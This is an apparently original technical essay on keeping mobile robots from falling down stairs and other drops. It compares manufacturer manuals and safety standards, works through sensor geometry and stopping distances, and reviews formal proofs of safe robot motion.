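That last condition can be hard to meet. The energy a barrier has to absorb is *mv*²/2, where *m* is the robot's mass and *v* its speed. For example, this is 2,250 joules for a loaded robot of 2,000 kg at 1.5 m/s, but 20 joules for a 40 kg delivery robot at 1 m/s. A plastic chain across the stairs might stop the delivery robot but not the heavier one.

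Omron's forbidden zones cannot replace a physical barrier because they are not interlocked. If a robot loses its position and crosses a zone's border, no separate safety device intervenes. Omron therefore requires users to install a physical barrier wherever there is a safety hazard or a risk of damage to property.

The *LD Platform Peripherals Guide*, for another Omron robot, describes a barrier with a different purpose, which is to make the drop visible to the robot's navigation laser so that the robot stops before reaching it. The robot can detect objects 190 mm tall, so the barrier must be at least that tall, and the guide recommends 250 mm because floors are uneven. The extra 60 mm is a small margin. If the robot tilts back by a little over one degree, its laser beam rises by 60 mm over a distance of 3 m and can pass over a barrier of the minimum height.

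A barrier of this kind turns a negative obstacle into an ordinary one, which laser scanners detect much better. But it need not be strong, so it can't be relied on to stop the robot if the laser fails. Lasers can also detect the barrier for the HD robot, but that barrier can physically stop the robot if they miss it.

The guide also calls for a forbidden zone of several feet before the drop and makes the user responsible for using the robot safely. All these instructions assume a known, prepared site.

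### Manuals for research and cleaning robots

Hello Robot sells the Stretch 4, a mobile robot with an arm, to researchers for use in controlled indoor environments. The company's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* requires users to keep the robot at least 3 m from ledges, kerbs and stairs, with an experienced person watching and ready to stop it.

Hello Robot does not explain why it chose 3 m, but that distance gives the supervisor time to act. The delivery robot needs 0.5 m to brake from 1 m/s, so a supervisor who saw it turn towards the stairs from 3 m away would have 2.5 seconds to press the stop button. From 1 m away, they would have half a second. The rule also keeps the robot off most landings and out of any corridor that passes close to a stairwell. Hello Robot adds that the stop button is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop and carries no safety guarantee, so the rule relies on a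 watchful supervisor and a button of unknown reliability.

eufy, which makes household robots, writes in *Is the S1 robot safe to run on uneven surfaces* that its S1 cleaning robot has six sensors on its underside that detect drops of 11.5 cm or more. For lower steps, it recommends setting no-go zones on the map. The 11.5 cm limit is low enough for an ordinary staircase, but it would not meet the earlier requirement for the delivery robot, which counted any fall of more than 3 cm as a drop. To avoid steps between 3 and 11.5 cm, the robot would depend on somebody having marked them on the map.

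A household cleaning robot has a protection that a costly industrial robot lacks, probably because a light, slow machine can stop within a few centimetres, so a sensor underneath it detects the edge early enough. A loaded transport robot needs earlier warning.

The warning from Mobile Industrial Robots also deserves more trust than eufy's 11.5 cm figure. Mobile Industrial Robots gains no sales by admitting that its robot cannot detect stairs in time, although the warning may protect it from legal claims. eufy is recommending its own product and reports no test, floor type or failure rate to support its figure.

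KEMARO's *Environment hazard* describes a setting on the K900 floor-cleaning robot that users choose for each room. At level 0, for rooms with no hazards, all safety features are off. Level 1, the default, is for rooms with moving objects but no drops. At this level, a robot in difficulty stops and tries to free itself by reversing. At level 2, for rooms with drops or stairs, a robot in difficulty stops, abandons the cleaning and waits for a person. KEMARO also requires physical protection at any drop of more than 2 m.

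The earlier requirement was for the delivery robot to back away from an edge, whereas KEMARO's robot stays put. KEMARO gives no reason, but a robot with one wheel over an edge could make matters worse by moving. The default setting is a weakness because it assumes that the room has no drops. If the user forgets to change it in a room that does have them, the robot will behave wrongly there.

### Which standard applies

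The rules for a robot depend on its job, even though a stairwell is equally dangerous to every robot. ISO 13482 applies to service robots. ISO's 2024 draft leaves driverless industrial trucks to ISO 3691-4, and cleaning robots to the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 63327 and IEC 60335-2-2. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, notes that ISO 3691-4 lists the autonomous mobile robot as an example of a driverless truck, so a robot that carries parcels in a warehouse may come under different rules from one that carries them in an office.

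The current edition of ISO 13482 is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which ISO last confirmed in 2020. It covers robots that serve, assist or carry people, a description that fits an office delivery robot only loosely. The draft revision suits the delivery robot better because it widens the scope to service robots in personal and professional use. It also removes the clauses on robots that carry people. ISO registered a final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

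The two editions also differ on what counts as harm. The 2014 edition includes harm to domestic animals and property where appropriate, while the draft primarily covers human safety. A robot that falls down an empty staircase and damages only itself is therefore a marginal case under the 2014 edition and mostly outside the scope of the draft.

Both editions cover sensing of the surroundings, limits on the robot's operating space, and navigation errors. The draft has separate clauses on sensing the travel surface and sensing objects. It defines a "hazardous surface condition" as a condition of the travel surface that creates an unacceptable risk, and gives the example of a surface on which a robot can roll over or slip. A stairwell fits the definition if missing floor counts as a condition of the travel surface.

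For most hazards, the draft has separate clauses on inherently safe design, safeguards and information for use. ISO's general standard on machinery ranks these in that order, so a designer should warn users only about risks that design and safeguards have not removed. A warning about stairs is therefore the weakest of the permitted measures. It is easier to defend when the manual also requires a barrier, as the Mobile Industrial Robots and Omron manuals do.

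ISO and the IEC sell their standards, and the free samples of ISO 13482 give the headings, scope and some definitions but not the requirements. The public can see that it has a clause on travel-surface sensing, but not what drop height the clause sets, if any, or how reliable the sensing has to be. The detailed requirements of the truck and cleaning-robot standards are also for sale. A building manager who has to decide whether "complies with ISO 13482" means that a robot will stop at the stairs cannot find out without buying the standard, and the 2014 edition costs 204 Swiss francs.

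### Tests and reliability

ISO (2020) has published a technical report of test methods for robots covered by ISO 13482. One test measures how far the robot stops from "concave terrain", the report's term for ground that falls away, and another measures the same distance for ground that rises. In other tests, the robot descends a step at low and at maximum speed, crosses a gap, brakes on a surface with uneven grip, and operates on a slippery floor. Together these cover most of the testing the delivery robot would need for a landing, including on a wet floor, which shortens its safety margin.

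ISO acknowledges that nobody had broadly implemented or evaluated these methods when it published them. Too few laboratories could carry them out for a round-robin trial, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare their results, so nobody knew whether a robot that stopped 20 cm from the edge in one laboratory would do so in another. ISO advises users to apply the tests with care.

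According to *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the manufacturer decides which tests to run and with which parameters, based on its own risk assessment, and may choose tests that are not in the report. This freedom is sensible for a robot with an unusual shape or job. However, two manufacturers can both report a successful test after using drops of different depths, and a manufacturer whose risk assessment overlooked stairs has no reason to run a drop test. The omission in the robot waiter's analysis would have carried over into its testing.

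The 2024 draft separately requires designers to work out how reliable a safety function must be, based on the severity of the harm, the probability of its occurring and the possibility of avoiding it. They express the result on one of two established scales, one of which is the ISO 13849-1 performance level, which runs from *a* to *e*. At level *d*, the average probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year would then average fewer than one such failure in 500 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots fewer than two a year.

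This figure covers faults in the control system, such as a broken sensor or a stuck relay. It does not cover a working sensor that misreads a dark carpet as a hole or a drop as solid ground, so a robot with very reliable drop-detection hardware can still fall.

### Measurement uncertainty in safety sensors

Even on a floor that suits it, a sensor gives a slightly different reading each time. IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people, treats a reading as metrologists do, as a range of values together with the probability that the true value lies within it. This lets software base a safety decision on the whole range. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 lists the specification among the documents needed to apply the standard.

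For example, suppose the delivery robot, whose limit for drops is 3 cm, has a sensor that measures floor height to within 2 cm with a probability of 95%. If the sensor reads 2 cm below floor level, the true depth is probably between 0 and 4 cm, and the robot has to stop because 4 cm would be a drop. For the same reason, it has to stop at any reading above 1 cm.

The door sills in the building are about 1 cm high, so the robot will now stop at many of them when it is about to step down. If the designer requires a probability of 99.7% instead, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the range widens to about 3 cm either way. The robot will then stop on roughly half of its readings of flat floor. Greater certainty about drops causes more needless stops unless the designer fits a better sensor or has the robot approach slowly and measure again.

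The probability in such a statement should come from measurements of the sensor under stated conditions. The confidence level that a robot's software attaches to a sensor interpretation need not be a true probability, so a designer who uses it instead gets a safety margin of unknown size.

### The European Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is to replace the Machinery Directive of 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the text as corrected in July 2023. The regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, defined as mobile machinery that can travel and work without constant interaction with an operator. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or do both. Where relevant, a supervisor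 must be able to receive information from the machine and stop it remotely.

The choice between enclosure and detection resembles the choice between a barrier and a sensor, although the lawmakers seem to have had collisions in mind. "Obstacle" describes a person or a wall better than a stairwell, and a manufacturer could argue that a hole is not an obstacle. That argument would not help much, because the regulation also requires a risk assessment that covers the machine's foreseeable use, and an office robot will foreseeably encounter stairs.

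The regulation sets goals and leaves the details to standards. The draft of ISO 13482 has separate annexes relating its clauses to the old directive and to the new regulation. If the European Commission lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a robot that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard, which must be bought, would then be the usual way to meet the law.

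### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Most safety rules for machines treat stopping as safe, and the simplest way to stop a motor is to cut its power. Without power, a wheeled delivery robot stands still, but a two-legged robot collapses because it needs its motors to constantly adjust its balance.

This changes how far from a drop the robot must stay. A humanoid 1.6 m tall that topples forwards can land with its head about 1.6 m from its feet. A margin of 0.2 m at the top of a staircase is enough for the delivery robot but would let the humanoid fall headfirst down the stairs after a correct emergency stop. Its designers could have it stay more than its own height from any edge, crouch before it comes closer, or keep its motors powered while it stands still. Keeping the motors powered does not help when the fault is in the motors or the battery.

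ISO is preparing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, on "dynamically stable industrial mobile robots". Sharif reports that it was still a working draft in January 2026 and that it explicitly includes two-legged and four-legged robots. The standard is for industrial robots, so a humanoid in a care home would need other rules even after ISO publishes it.

### Prescriptive numbers or goals

A prescriptive rule fixes a number or a method, such as a barrier at least 190 mm tall. A goal-based rule states the required result, such as "the robot shall not fall", and leaves the means to the designer. The better choice depends partly on how much the rule-makers know about where the robot will work.

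In 2017, the committee drafting the American safety standard for industrial mobile robots discussed a mobile base and a robot arm from different manufacturers, each with its own handheld controller (Anandan, 2017, *Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Standards on the Forefront*). The committee could specify which controller takes priority, or require a single point of control and let the manufacturer or integrator work out how to provide it. It leaned towards the second option. Its chair, Michael Gerstenberger, did not want to block technology that nobody knew about when the committee wrote the standard. A member from Procter & Gamble gave the example of detecting people, which robots had long done with laser scanners and might soon do better with three-dimensional vision.

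This committee could give designers some freedom because its standard covered only factories, warehouses and similar sites, where it expected only adults with some training to be near the robots. It left out robots that deal with the public. Setting a goal is riskier in a public building, where a designer's poor choice may injure someone with no training.

Sharif makes a stronger case against fixed rules, arguing that standards built around fenced robot arms do not suit machines that learn new tasks and move among people. He wants safety zones that grow and shrink in real time as the robot and the things around it move. He also prefers a set of varied, cheaper sensors, tested as a whole, to expensive components with individual safety ratings. Sharif is a founder of 3Laws, a robot-safety company, so he has a commercial interest in this change.

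His first proposal makes sense for drops. The delivery robot needs 0.8 m to stop at 1 m/s but less than 0.3 m at 0.5 m/s, so a fixed distance of 3 m would keep it out of corridors that it could use safely at low speed. However, the software can calculate a zone around a drop only if it has found the drop, while a person can enforce a fixed distance even if the software has missed it.

The case for using different kinds of sensors depends on whether they fail together. If each of two sensors misses one drop in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same drop one time in 10,000. If both fail on the same glossy floor, the second sensor adds almost nothing. Sharif asks for diverse sensors for this reason, but someone still has to run a quantitative test to find out whether they fail together.

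Anyone can check a numerical limit. A laboratory can place eufy's robot at an 11.5 cm step and see whether it stops, and a buyer can compare the result with a rival robot's. But a fixed limit may not suit the place where the robot is used. A robot that passes a test with a 20 cm step may fail at an 8 cm kerb, a hole narrower than its wheelbase, or an open metal grating that no committee had considered. Manufacturers may then design for the tested step and neglect other hazards.

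A standard for unknown environments has to start with a goal, because no committee can list every kind of drop. But a goal alone lets each manufacturer judge its own success, so the standard could also fix the test procedure and require manufacturers to publish the limits within which their robot passes. For example, a manufacturer might declare that its robot, moving at up to 0.6 m/s on dry matt floors, stops at least 10 cm before any drop deeper than 5 cm. A laboratory could check those figures, and a building manager with polished floors would know that the declaration did not apply to their building.

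## What geometry says about how late a drop can be seen

Mobile Industrial Robots tells its customers not to rely on its robot to detect stairs in time to stop. A robot can stop in time only if its sensor detects the drop from farther away than the distance the robot needs to stop. A designer can calculate both distances from a few measurements before building anything.

### Why a trench is harder to see than a box

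Suppose a sensor at height *H* above a flat floor faces a trench of width *w*, whose near edge is at range *R*. The floor in front hides most of the trench, and from a distance only a strip at the top of the far wall is in view. For small angles, measured in radians, the sensor looks down at about *H*/*R* to the near edge and *H*/(*R* + *w*) to the far edge. The visible strip fills the difference:

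*H*/*R* − *H*/(*R* + *w*) = *Hw*/(*R*(*R* + *w*)).

When *R* is much larger than *w*, doubling the range cuts this angle to about a quarter. An obstacle of height *h* standing on the floor fills an angle of about *h*/*R*, which only halves when the range doubles. Matthies and Rankin published this analysis in 2003, and *Off-road Obstacle Classification and Traversability Analysis in the Presence of Negative Obstacles* (Larson, 2011) uses it to explain why vehicles detect ditches so late.

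The table compares a box 0.5 m tall with a trench 1 m wide, for a sensor 0.5 m above the floor.

| Range | Angle of the box | Angle of the trench | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.10 rad (5.7°) | 0.017 rad (0.95°) | 6 |
| 10 m | 0.05 rad (2.9°) | 0.0045 rad (0.26°) | 11 |

A laser scanner with beams 0.5° apart vertically would put about 11 beams on the box at 5 m but only two on the trench. At 10 m, it would put about six on the box, and the trench would fall between two beams about half the time.

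The visible strip is also shallow, because the line of sight over the near edge descends by only *Hw*/*R* as it crosses the trench, or 10 cm at a range of 5 m. At that range, a trench 20 cm deep looks the same as a shaft 20 m deep. This matters less for the delivery robot, which must treat any fall of more than 3 cm as a drop, than for an off-road vehicle that could roll through a shallow ditch.

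These formulas become inaccurate at close range. At 0.8 m the approximation gives 20° for the trench, while Larson's exact formula, arctan(*H*/*R*) − arctan(*H*/(*R* + *w*)), gives 16.5°.

### Descending stairs

A descending staircase has no far wall just beyond the edge. The line of sight that just clears the top step slopes down at arctan(*H*/*R*), and any surface that falls away more steeply stays hidden below it. Stairs with steps 17.5 cm high and 28 cm deep slope at 32°. With its sensor at 0.5 m, the delivery robot can see them only when it is less than 0.5/tan 32°, or 0.8 m, from the edge. From 2 m away, it can see slopes of up to 14°, which includes a wheelchair ramp but not stairs.

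The floor blocks every straight line from the sensor to the steps, so better software or a finer scanner would not change the 0.8 m. The limit also applies to a camera in the same position.

The sensor also needs beams that point down steeply enough. The sensors on the Spot robots reached only 16.5° below the horizontal. If a robot carries a sensor with that limit level, a 32° staircase never comes into view, even at the edge.

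A robot may get indirect evidence sooner. Suppose the stairwell has a wall 4.8 m beyond the top step. From 2 m away, a beam that just clears the edge hits this wall 1.2 m below floor level, and software can infer from that reading that the floor has ended. The reading doesn't show whether stairs, a ramp or a pit lies in between, but the confirmed-floor rule doesn't require that information.

Thermal cameras can also help outdoors at night. *Virtual Surfaces* cites earlier work that used them to find hollows, which stay warmer than the ground around them. This contrast may not exist in a heated building.

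### How far the robot travels before it stops

For reaction time *T*, speed *v*, braking deceleration *a* and a buffer *B* that the designer adds for safety, the distance a robot needs is

*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *B*.

Without a buffer, the delivery robot needs 0.8 m to stop from 1 m/s, as calculated earlier. The stairs come into view at 0.8 m, so a robot that waits to detect them will stop with its front exactly above the edge if everything works perfectly. But under the earlier requirement, every wheel has to stay 0.2 m from the edge. If the front wheels sit 0.15 m behind the robot's front, the buffer has to be at least 0.05 m, which brings the total to 0.85 m and means the robot detects the stairs 5 cm too late.

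In theory, slowing to 0.96 m/s would solve this. The next table gives the highest speed at which the robot can stop before the edge, without any buffer, for other sensor positions. These speeds apply if the sensor has beams pointing down at 32° and the robot's body doesn't block them.

| Sensor height | Distance behind the robot's front | Front to edge when stairs appear | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
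| 0.25 m | 0 | 0.4 m | 0.64 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.8 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.74 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0 | 1.6 m | 1.51 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.3 m | 1.3 m | 1.34 m/s |

Doubling the sensor's height doubles the warning distance but raises the permitted speed by only half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Moving the sensor back reduces the warning distance and can put the robot's own body in the way. A beam at 32° from a sensor 0.5 m above the floor and 0.3 m behind the front of the robot passes the front at a height of 0.31 m, so anything taller there would block it. The robots in *Virtual Surfaces* carried their sensors near the front for this reason.

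Raising a sensor also enlarges the blind area close to it. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), raising a roadside laser scanner from 1.5 m to 2.5 m had this effect, although it shortened the stretch of hidden ground behind a vehicle from about 10 m to 4.6 m. If the delivery robot's lowest beam points 40° downwards, raising the sensor from 0.5 m to 1 m extends the unseen floor in front of it from 0.6 m to 1.2 m. A second sensor near the floor could cover this gap, or the software could store earlier measurements of that floor, taken from further away.

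Slow software can add more to a robot's stopping distance than weak brakes. *Virtual Surfaces* describes a system whose map took seconds to show that a drop was too steep after the robot could first observe this. The software did not allow for the delay, and the researchers warn of a significant risk that the robot would drive off the edge before the map showed the danger. With a reaction time of 2 s, the delivery robot would need 2.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. To stop within 0.8 m, it would have to travel at 0.37 m/s.

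Downhill slopes also lengthen the stopping distance. *LWIR passive perception system for stealthy unmanned ground vehicle night operations*, by Lee, Rankin and colleagues, gives a formula for a vehicle on an incline. With their values for gravel (a friction coefficient of 0.6, a reaction time of 0.5 s and a buffer of 2 m), a vehicle at 5 m/s needs 6.6 m on level ground and 10.3 m on a 20° descent. The effect could be worse for the delivery robot, because on a wheelchair ramp that falls 1 m in 12, gravity cancels about 0.8 m/s² of its 1 m/s² of braking. Unless its brakes can apply more force, the stopping distance grows from 0.8 m to about 3 m, so a requirement written for level floors can't be relied on for a staircase at the foot of a ramp.

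### Fast vehicles outdoors

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and the angle a trench takes up in the robot's view shrinks with the square of distance. When braking makes up most of the stopping distance, doubling the speed therefore divides the trench's angle at the last point where the robot can still stop by about 16.

The effect is milder in Larson's figures, because they include a reaction time of 0.25 s and a buffer of 2 m. His large off-road vehicle needs 7.2 m to stop from 24 km/h and 19.4 m from 48 km/h. Seen from a sensor 1.81 m above the ground, as in his simulations, a hole 1 m wide spans 1.8° at 7.2 m and 0.26° at 19.4 m. The vehicle's scanner spreads 64 beams over 26.8°, or roughly one every 0.4°. About four beams would enter the hole at 7.2 m, but often none would at 19.4 m.

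Long slopes can also be confirmed only within a narrow range of distances. Larson calculated that the range was 4.76 m to 5.91 m for the large vehicle and a decline steeper than 20°. Closer ground lay below the lowest beam, and farther away the beams' angle was too shallow to show the slope. His stopping formula limits a vehicle that waits for this confirmation to about 20 km/h. He therefore has the vehicle slow down for a *potential* drop, such as an unexplained gap in the data, and treat the drop as impassable only after confirming it.

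*Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) reports the same problem in trials with a real vehicle. The researchers limited the software to 5 m/s for safety. The near ground often hid the descent into a ditch from both the laser scanner and the camera until the last moment, and the software then braked sharply. A human expert who already knew the ditch slowed down more comfortably, but would have lost that advantage on an unfamiliar course.

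*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) turns this into a general condition. The vehicle's stopping distance must not exceed the range within which the system always detects an obstacle, minus the distance the vehicle travels while its computer processes the data. The designer has to assume that there is an obstacle just beyond that range. Proofs of safe motion build on conditions like this.

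### What a missing reading can mean

A gap in the readings may be the only early sign of a drop, but a scanner also leaves gaps on an intact floor. If its beams are Δ radians apart and the sensor is at height *H*, neighbouring returns at range *R* are roughly Δ*R*²/*H* apart, so the spacing grows with the square of range. For beams 0.5° apart and a sensor 0.5 m above the floor, exact trigonometry gives a spacing of 2 cm at 1 m, 8 cm at 2 m, 0.5 m at 5 m and 2.1 m at 10 m.

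A trench narrower than the spacing between two returns can lie between them without changing either. For an object standing on the ground, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) calculates the smallest height that a scanner always detects at each distance. The equivalent for a trench is a minimum width. With the scanner described above, a trench at 10 m must be more than 2 m wide to guarantee that a beam enters it.

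Software therefore has to compare each gap with the gap that flat ground would produce. *ACZ-GSeg* (2026), which separates ground from other objects in laser data, adjusts the size of its map sections to match how points thin out with range. Larson's method flags a gap if it is wide enough to trap the vehicle and wider than flat ground would produce with 1.5 times the normal angle between beams. It then looks for a fall in height or a steep rise behind the gap, since a rise could be the far side of a ditch.

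Larson also tried a trained classifier, which failed when the points became too sparse. In simulations of a small robot on smooth ground, it worked to about 8 m. Beyond that it labelled every gap as a drop, which would make a robot that obeyed it stop repeatedly. Larson suspects that at those distances the normal spacing between returns exceeded the 0.5 m width of the holes.

A dark or wet floor can also leave a gap in the scan. *SurfFill* (2025) notes that whole sections of a scan may go missing because dark surfaces return weak signals. A film of water reflects much of the laser pulse away from the scanner, as a mirror would. Wet roads were the main cause of lost points on road surfaces in the driving data that *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) analyses. *Robo3D* (2023) simulates this loss by deleting each ground point whose weakened return falls below the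 scanner's noise level.

A wet landing therefore both lengthens the delivery robot's stopping distance and removes readings the robot needs to confirm that the floor is there.

Objects standing on the floor also leave gaps in the data behind them. *Blast Hole Seeking and Dipping* (2025) describes a robot that inspects holes 24 to 30 cm across at mine sites. The paper reports that missing returns from the opening were the most reliable sign of a hole, but that irregular heaps of earth around the holes also produced "phantom holes" that could mislead the robot. This robot has a rough position for each hole in advance, whereas a delivery robot in an unfamiliar building has no such list to check a gap against.

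Some equipment doesn't record that a beam failed to return. According to *Virtual Surfaces*, the software supplied with the scanner could not distinguish a surface beyond the maximum range from one closer than the minimum, and could not reliably determine the direction of a beam that did not return. At a platform edge above deep water, which can absorb the beams, the map might have contained nothing. Mapping methods that fill in unseen ground need some readings to work from.

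Moving closer resolves some of these cases, because the spacing between beams on the floor shrinks quickly and the beams reach past the objects that cast shadows. Moving closer may not help on a black or wet floor, where the robot can still get no return.

### A model that includes speed and scanner rotation

The basic formulas assume the sensor takes one picture from one place, but a real scanner makes several sweeps as the vehicle approaches, and the software combines them. *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar and Numerical Validation* (Goodin, Carrillo and colleagues, 2021) adds up the laser points that fall inside a hole over successive sweeps. At 10 sweeps a second, a vehicle at 2.5 m/s advances 0.25 m between sweeps and one at 17.5 m/s advances 1.75 m, so the slower vehicle collects more points.

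The hole in the study was 1 m across and 0.6 m deep. It counted as detected only if it contained more than 12.5 points on average and the scanner measured at least half its depth. The study compared a scanner 2 m up on an off-road vehicle with scanners on a drone 40 m up.

For the ground vehicle, the model gave detection ranges below 10 m that hardly changed with speed, because of the depth condition. The scanner can observe only *Hw*/*R* of the far wall, so to measure 0.3 m of it from a height of 2 m, the scanner has to be within 2 × 1/0.3 = 6.7 m of a hole 1 m wide, however many sweeps it makes. From a height of 40 m, the same calculation gives 133 m, which is beyond the scanners' range of 100 to 125 m.

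Goodin and colleagues regard a speed as unsafe when the stopping distance exceeds the detection range. They plot the two distances but don't tabulate limiting speeds. Their stopping formula gives a limiting speed of 8.6 m/s (31 km/h) for a detection range of 10 m, and about 6.3 m/s for 6.7 m. They report detection ranges of 60 to 110 m for the drone, which exceeded the ground vehicle's stopping distance at every speed they tested. At the highest of these speeds, 17.5 m/s, the vehicle needs about 30 m to stop.

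The researchers then checked the model with a physics-based simulation of 25 approaches at each of seven speeds. The software detected the hole from the drone at average ranges of 58 to 97 m, in reasonable agreement with the model, but did not detect it in any of the ground vehicle's 175 approaches. Goodin and colleagues suggest that the model overestimated detection because it counts fractions of laser points, whereas a real beam either enters the hole or misses it.

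By this evidence, the limiting speed for the ground vehicle was zero with that scanner and detection method. The study involved no real vehicle or hole, and another method might have needed fewer points. The formulas give an upper limit on how far away a sensor in a given position can observe a drop, and a designer can reject a robot whose stopping distance exceeds that limit. A robot that passes this check may still have software that misinterprets the readings. Even from the drone, with tens of metres to spare, the software missed the hole in 2% to 11% of approaches, depending on the scanner.

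## What proofs of safe motion guarantee, and on what assumptions

If a robot's stopping distance is shorter than the range at which it detects a drop, it should stop in time on a single approach to an edge. Designers want a guarantee for every approach on every path in an unsurveyed building, and researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for mobile robots. The methods below are all based on the idea that the robot must always have a safe way out. For the delivery robot, this means a stopping path entirely on confirmed floor.

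### The stopping-path argument

Suppose the delivery robot's software makes a new decision at least once every 0.3 s. Before letting the robot drive on, the software checks that the robot could travel until the next decision and then brake to a stop without leaving confirmed floor. If the check fails, the robot brakes along the path that passed the previous check.

We can prove by induction that this rule is enough. The induction hypothesis is that the robot and the path it would cover by braking now are both on confirmed floor.

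- At the start, the robot stands still on confirmed floor. Its braking path has no length, so the statement is true.
- If the robot drives on, the software has already checked the floor up to the next decision and the braking path after it. The statement is therefore still true at the next decision.
- If the robot brakes, it moves along a path that was already on confirmed floor, and the rest of that path is on the same floor.

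The robot can only drive on or brake, so the statement stays true however long the robot runs. A failed check does no harm, because the robot can always fall back on the earlier path.

The proof uses several assumptions, and the robot can fall if any one of them is false.

| Assumption | For the delivery robot | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | It slows at 1 m/s² or more | The floor is wet |
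| Timing | The software decides at least every 0.3 s | The computer stalls |
| Path | The robot follows the path it checked | Somebody pushes it |
| Correct sensing | Confirmed floor really is floor and can carry the robot | A tarpaulin covers a hole |
| Unchanging floor | Confirmed floor stays sound | Somebody opens a hatch |
| Safe start | The robot starts at rest on confirmed floor | Somebody switches it on with one wheel over a step |
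| Safe standstill | A stopped robot stays where it is | A two-legged robot loses power and topples |

Designers can weaken the assumption that the floor doesn't change. They need only assume that each patch of floor stays sound from the time the robot last observes it until the robot has driven off it. If the software discards old observations and looks again, this period lasts seconds rather than a whole working day, though somebody could still open a hatch during it.

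### A proof that a computer checks

The argument above treats motion as a series of steps along a known path. Real robots accelerate, turn and move continuously between decisions, and a person checking a proof of all this by hand can easily miss a case. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore used KeYmaera, a theorem prover, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. They combined the robot's control program with the differential equations of its motion in a single model, and wrote each guarantee in the form

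start condition → [program] safety condition.

This means that every state the program can reach from a permitted start meets the safety condition.

The robot in the basic model may always brake, and may stay put once it has stopped. It may accelerate onto a new curve only if its distance from the nearest obstacle is greater than

*v*²/(2*a*) + (*A*/*a* + 1)(*AT*²/2 + *Tv*),

where *v* is its speed, *a* its braking deceleration, *A* its greatest acceleration and *T* the longest time between decisions. The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second covers a robot that accelerates as hard as it can until the next decision and then has to lose the extra speed as well.

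With *A* = 0, the formula reduces to the stopping distance from the previous section, which is 0.8 m for the delivery robot at 1 m/s. If the robot can also accelerate at 1 m/s², the distance rises to 1.19 m. A designer who tested the robot only at a steady speed would not discover that it sometimes needs another 0.39 m to stop.

The proof shows that the distance to the obstacle stays above the braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*), through every cycle, which is the same condition as in the induction above. Because the formula uses symbols instead of specific numbers, one proof covers all values of speed, braking and reaction time. For a robot that decides every 0.05 s and can both accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², the researchers calculate a safe distance of 0.61 m at 1 m/s. If the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, that robot may travel at up to 1.48 m/s.

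The model is conservative in places. It treats the robot as a point, so a designer must enlarge the obstacles to allow for its body. It also requires the full safe distance along one of two perpendicular axes, which simplifies the arithmetic but means a robot may have to stay up to 1.41 times that distance from an obstacle diagonally ahead.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove a theorem for a robot that cannot see all around it, but it fits a stairwell badly. The robot must be able to stop before its curve leaves its field of view. If it stays inside that field and hits something that was invisible when it chose the curve, the collision counts as the obstacle's fault. This division of responsibility is reasonable between two vehicles, but not between a robot and a stairwell, which cannot move out of the way. The model also describes the field of view by its angle alone. A robot driving in a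 straight line never leaves that angle, so the rule does not limit its speed towards a drop that the near floor hides.

A designer can avoid this problem by treating every point on the border of the confirmed floor as a stationary obstacle. The basic theorem then applies, and the robot stops before the border whether or not anything dangerous lies beyond it.

### Reachability in unseen space

Turning away is sometimes a better way for a robot to stay on confirmed floor than braking along its planned path. In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019), Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues calculate all the states from which some manoeuvre keeps the robot inside the space it has already seen. A state includes the robot's position and heading and, in some of their models, its speed.

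Their software treats everything unseen as an obstacle. For each state *x*, it defines *l*(*x*) as the distance to the border of the known free space, positive inside and negative outside. It then calculates *V*(*x*), the lowest *l* the robot will reach from *x* if it steers and brakes as well as possible despite the worst possible disturbances, such as slipping wheels. If *V* is positive, the robot can stay in known free space for ever. The other states form the backward reachable set, which the software finds by working backwards from the forbidden space.

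For a delivery robot driving straight towards a border *d* metres away, with no disturbances, the best manoeuvre is to brake, and

*V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

When the robot is moving at 1 m/s and is 0.3 m from the border, *l* is 0.3 but *V* is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The robot is still on the floor, but it can no longer stay there by braking. Mitsch and colleagues keep the condition that *V* is positive throughout their proof. Reachability analysis extends this condition to vehicles that have no simple braking path. The car in Bajcsy and colleagues' main example cannot travel below 0.1 m/s, so it never stops. Its safe states are those from which it can keep turning inside known space.

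The robot's ordinary planner chooses every command while *V* is positive. When the robot reaches the boundary of the safe set, a safety controller takes over and steers it back inside. In theory the controller can wait until that last moment, but the delivery robot travels 0.3 m before it reacts, so its designer would have to make the controller take over at least 0.3 m earlier.

Calculating *V* from scratch took 21 to 52 seconds on average in the researchers' simulations, far too slow for a moving robot. They reduced this to between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds by starting from the previous result and updating it only where the robot had seen something new. They proved that starting from the previous result never classifies an unsafe state as safe, and in the simulations the faster method wrongly rejected at most about 0.5% of states. The robot can keep using an old safe set until the new one is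 ready, because seeing more space can only enlarge the set.

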